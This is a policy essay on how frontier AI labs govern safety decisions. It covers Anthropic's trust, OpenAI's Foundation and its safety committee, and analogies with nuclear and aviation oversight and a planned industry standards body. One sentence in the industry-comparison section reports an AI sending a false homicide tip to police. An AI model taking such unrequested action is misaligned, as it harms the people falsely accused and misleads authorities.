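Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share is eliminated or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. Anthropic would then have roughly the protection of an ordinary public benefit corporation, which its founders had considered inadequate.

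### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which held a 26% stake. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, whereas Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove only four of Anthropic's seven directors.

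The memorandum also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

In the hypothetical case, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the model and might recommend the two-month fix. By default, the chief executive or someone they designate would then decide whether the model was safe enough. If they decided to launch on Monday, the committee could halt the launch on Friday without replacing anyone. Anthropic's trustees could not act nearly as fast by changing the board. But the launch goes ahead if the committee does nothing, so its members need to hear about the problem in time and be willing to act.

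Their willingness is open to doubt because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they are responsible for a business that a delay would hurt. OpenAI has kept the two boards partly separate. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

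Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA and Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little real control over the business. Aprill was less sure about the shared directors, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also noted that such companies have to publish little, which makes it hard to know how well they are governed.

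OpenAI's arrangement has one clear advantage over Anthropic's. OpenAI made its promises to a public official who has no stake in the company's profits and can object if it breaks them. In the lawyers' account of Anthropic's trust, the company itself and some of its stockholders are listed as the enforcers.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors already had strong legal powers when they dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. Employees revolted, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

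An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. We therefore cannot infer from the episode how employees would respond to a board that delayed a dangerous model and explained why. It does show that directors may be unable to sustain a decision they have the legal right to make.

A frontier developer needs skilled staff and a great deal of money, and it can lose either. If researchers leave for a competitor, the directors control a company that can no longer build its product. If investors withhold funds, the company cannot pay for computing power. On this view, the pursuit of profit gradually weakens any structure meant to protect a mission, because the people in charge of the mission come to depend on those who supply the money and talent.

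Changing who elects the directors does little about this. The OpenAI Foundation's right to replace every director would not have helped in 2023, when the nonprofit's board already controlled the company and backed down anyway. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees have a formal way to overrule the trustees, whereas Altman's supporters had to threaten OpenAI's future to get a similar result.

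Investors can also influence Anthropic without voting. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Anthropic blacked out the targets in its public filing. If a delay caused the company to miss a target, it could lose far more than the sales. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The directors have to find the rest of that money, even though the trustees who elect them may not need it themselves.

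The best reply is that keeping a safety commitment rarely requires a board to dismiss a popular chief executive, which is the hardest thing it can attempt. Employees who would quit if Altman were fired might accept a two-month delay to a release, especially if their own safety team had asked for it. OpenAI's committee can now impose such a delay without removing the chief executive. The delay may also be affordable. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so losing a tenth of it for two months would cost about $1.1 billion, less than 1% of its cash.

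This reply is convincing for a short delay backed by clear evidence. It is weaker for a year-long pause, or for repeated delays while competitors keep releasing models. Employees might then leave and investors might refuse to invest more, no matter who had elected the board. Anthropic's founders said they needed the trust partly because the laws that restrain other dangerous industries had not caught up with AI. Such laws could also restrain competitors, which a trust inside one company cannot do.

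## The case for outside rules, as in nuclear power and aviation

In December 2023, soon after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI, the Harvard corporate governance scholar Roberto Tallarita argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that a company's own structures can restrain it only for a while. According to a summary in Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help during a transition, but expects governments will have to take charge of catastrophic risks from AI.

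One reason for outside rules is that profit pulls companies away from their missions, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Tallarita says nobody has yet designed a structure that prevents it. Making directors independent removes their reasons to side with investors or executives but gives them no reason to work hard for the public. Tallarita would therefore add incentives tied to the social goal and outside scrutiny of the board's decisions. A board that wants to "pull the plug" on an AI system will be too late if the system has already become uncontrollable.

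A regulator that acts only after an accident would also be too late, so Tallarita's argument mainly supports rules that take effect before a company releases a dangerous model, or before it trains one.

### A safety committee required by law

Some outside rules would work through the board. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that states require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety from universities, AI labs or other private companies. The venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates.

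The committee would monitor the risks with help from in-house and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits, and set up a way to hold management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit, compensation and nominating committees of listed companies. The federal regulation they cite mostly requires companies to disclose whether they have such committees, but the precedent is sound, because since 2002 federal law has made stock exchanges require listed companies to have an independent audit committee. They admit that their rule would cost startups money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies it.

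The main advantage of a mandatory committee over a voluntary one is that a company could not abolish it after a disagreement or fill it with executives. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed, under a White House accord, to aim to convene voluntary committees by January 31, 2027. But the committee Fan and Nguyen propose would only make recommendations to the board, whereas OpenAI's existing one can halt a release. Fan and Nguyen also name no penalty for a company that ignores the rule. A company could escape one state's law by reincorporating in another, as SpaceX did when it moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The rule would also not cover Google and Meta, because it applies to startups.

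Tallarita might also object to the membership, because Tallarita wants directors with "cognitive distance", meaning they see AI's risks differently from the people who build it, and suspects the OpenAI board that fired Altman had too many AI experts. Fan and Nguyen would recruit from a community in which, they say, everyone knows of each other. Such experts can tell whether a safety test is any good, but they may share the developers' blind spots.

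### Three bodies at a nuclear plant

Nuclear power shows how a company's own safety body can work alongside outside ones. US plant operators have safety review boards, which typically combine senior staff with outside experts. The boards examine incidents and proposed plant changes, and advise the executives in charge. Management can overrule these boards, which resemble OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

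The second body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), belongs to the industry. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not been told what was learned there. Before the end of 1979, the utilities founded INPO to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and gives the plant a rating.

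The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine a company or close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) explains why companies listen to it anyway. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, so chief executives have a reason to put pressure on a colleague whose plant is badly run. INPO keeps its ratings from the public but shares them among the chief executives. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

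The third body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency. Nobody can operate a commercial reactor without its license. It stations its own inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown.

Peer review may depend on a regulator's power to shut a plant down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer-review body, criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the company's two top executives left.

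The average US reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. How much INPO contributed to this drop is hard to determine, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Commercial pressure can influence a licensing regulator too. In late 2001, the NRC let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant delay an inspection for cracks. A few months later, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

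In the hypothetical dispute over a Monday launch, a safety review board could advise the chief executive to wait. Peer reviewers might have noticed months earlier that the safety team was testing the wrong version of the model. But only a licensing regulator could make the launch illegal, and it could also hold the competitor's model to the same standard.

### Why air accident investigators only recommend

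In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules and certifies aircraft, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s because a bad rule or a careless inspection may contribute to a crash. If the FAA investigated such a crash, it might blame the pilot to avoid finding fault with itself.

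The investigators can recommend changes but cannot order them. If they wrote the rules, they would have the FAA's conflict of interest after the next crash. They would also have to consider what each change would cost the airlines, which could affect what they were willing to call a cause. As things stand, they can publish whatever they think would have prevented the crash, and the government has 90 days to respond formally. But the FAA can decline a recommendation or take years to act on it.

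Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" along these lines in 2016. Such a board would not have stopped the Monday launch. But if the model later helped an amateur break into a hospital's network, the board's investigators could find out what the safety team had warned about and who had overruled it, and every other developer could read their findings.

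### Boeing and the duty of oversight

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software pushed the plane's nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor.

The FAA had certified the plane, but it had delegated much of the work, including much of the review of that software, to Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the House of Representatives. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. The FAA had the power to ground the plane but depended on Boeing for its knowledge of it, much as part-time directors depend on executives. An AI regulator without its own experts and access to models could easily end up in the same position.

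Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware. Directors can breach their duty of oversight by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring its warnings. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to the directors of an ice cream maker who had no system for monitoring food safety. In September 2021, the Court of Chancery ruled that Boeing's shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach.

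The court reasoned that safety was "mission critical" for a company that builds airplanes. Yet no board committee was specifically responsible for it, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and no rule required management to report safety problems to them. Management chose what to tell them, usually from a business point of view. According to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. The court held that Boeing's formal compliance with FAA requirements did not show that the directors had done their own job.

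The court ruled at an early stage, when courts assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and the case never went to trial. The two sides settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience.

Model safety is plausibly as central to a frontier developer as airplane safety is to Boeing, especially if the company's founding documents mention it. A board that hears about safety only from a slide shortly before each launch would be worryingly similar to Boeing's. Directors of AI companies would therefore be wise to make a committee responsible for safety, receive safety reports on a fixed schedule, require management to tell them about serious test results even if it considers them harmless, and record how they respond to warnings.

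Directors' duty of oversight requires only effort, so directors who weigh a safety team's warning can probably still approve a launch. Shareholders usually sue only after a disaster, and any money goes to the company rather than to the victims. Delaware courts have also been more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring violations of the law than for taking unwise business risks, and AI developers have far fewer safety laws to violate than planemakers do. One such law is California's SB 53, passed in 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. More such rules would strengthen the duty of oversight, because directors who let the company break them would be easier to sue.

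### How well the comparison holds

Several scholars have drawn on these industries in their work on AI. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical audits, in which auditors look inside the model or have other privileged access to it, because these audits involve sensitive information and a mistake could do serious harm. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a company's governance and security, and test models from the outside. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety.

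In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Schuett and their colleagues discuss licensing and point to its use in air travel and power generation.

The comparison is weak in some respects. Aviation regulators have learned from a century of crashes, most of which left wreckage and many of which left recordings, while AI has no comparable record. The US government's AI task force plans a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October 2026. That month, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the task force warned companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*,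 note that this warning fits oddly with a voluntary system.

AI also lacks agreed standards. The FAA expects a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have established ways to estimate this. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a model that helps strangers with almost any task. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) finds "no settled science" of frontier assessment. The paper, whose three authors include former AI chiefs at the National Security Agency and the US standards institute, adds that a certificate means little when the system keeps changing.

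AI also changes much faster. Certifying the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, took about five years. A developer might release more than a dozen models in that time.

The difference in liability may matter most for peer review. If an accident at any US reactor costs more than its owner's insurance covers, every other reactor's owner must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers have no such arrangement. Many utilities also had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost no customers by helping one another. A frontier developer would give away its most valuable secrets by letting rivals inspect its models, and it might gain customers from a rival's accident.

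Supporters of outside rules can reply that nuclear power and aviation also once lacked most of these things. The federal government began licensing pilots and aircraft under a 1926 law, when aviation was young and its leaders wanted regulation to win the public's trust. In the 1950s, insurers had too little experience of nuclear accidents to offer full coverage, so Congress passed a 1957 law limiting liability. Owners' shared contributions came only in 1975, and until that year the same agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The regulators helped create the records and standards that now make their work possible.

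The history of nuclear power and aviation is a good argument against waiting for a mature science of AI testing. It is less reassuring about safety, because much of the learning followed deaths or near-disasters. An industry can improve this way if each accident is limited and investigators can study it afterwards, but Tallarita fears an AI accident that would meet neither condition.

Some members of Congress want to start with strict rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, much like a reactor license. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, as the NRC does at power plants, and would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve.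 The act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body of their own. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed a US body to test the most powerful models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the US brokerage industry and is funded by it. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of offering them in the United States.

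FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. The companies also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The project could still gain some official standing, since the chair of the government's task force may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

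The authority would write standards for outside testing, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors. It would also define what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. That would fill a gap, because each developer now largely decides for itself what its promises require. The table compares the plan, as of September 2026, with the two older bodies.

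| | INPO | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary in law, but insurance requires it | Required by law for most brokerage firms | Undecided |
| Government's role | The NRC separately licenses and inspects plants | The SEC supervises it and approves its rules | None |
| Own inspections | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Pressure on members | Ratings shared with other chief executives, insurance premiums | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
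| Members share the cost of an accident | Yes, under federal law | Not applicable | No |

Like INPO and FINRA, the authority could draw on the industry's expertise and write rules faster than Congress. Hassabis expects companies to provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive computing power and sought-after staff. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose ratings lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends funding the writing of standards only with money from outside the industry. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving public representatives more board seats than industry representatives.

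Critics also worry that the authority could serve its founders' commercial interests. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Smaller companies might have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

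The opposite problem is that a powerful competitor may stay out. As of September, the planners did not expect to include Meta in the first round of assessments, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly helped stall the federal version. A member that delayed a model to meet the authority's standards could therefore lose customers to a company that had never agreed to them.
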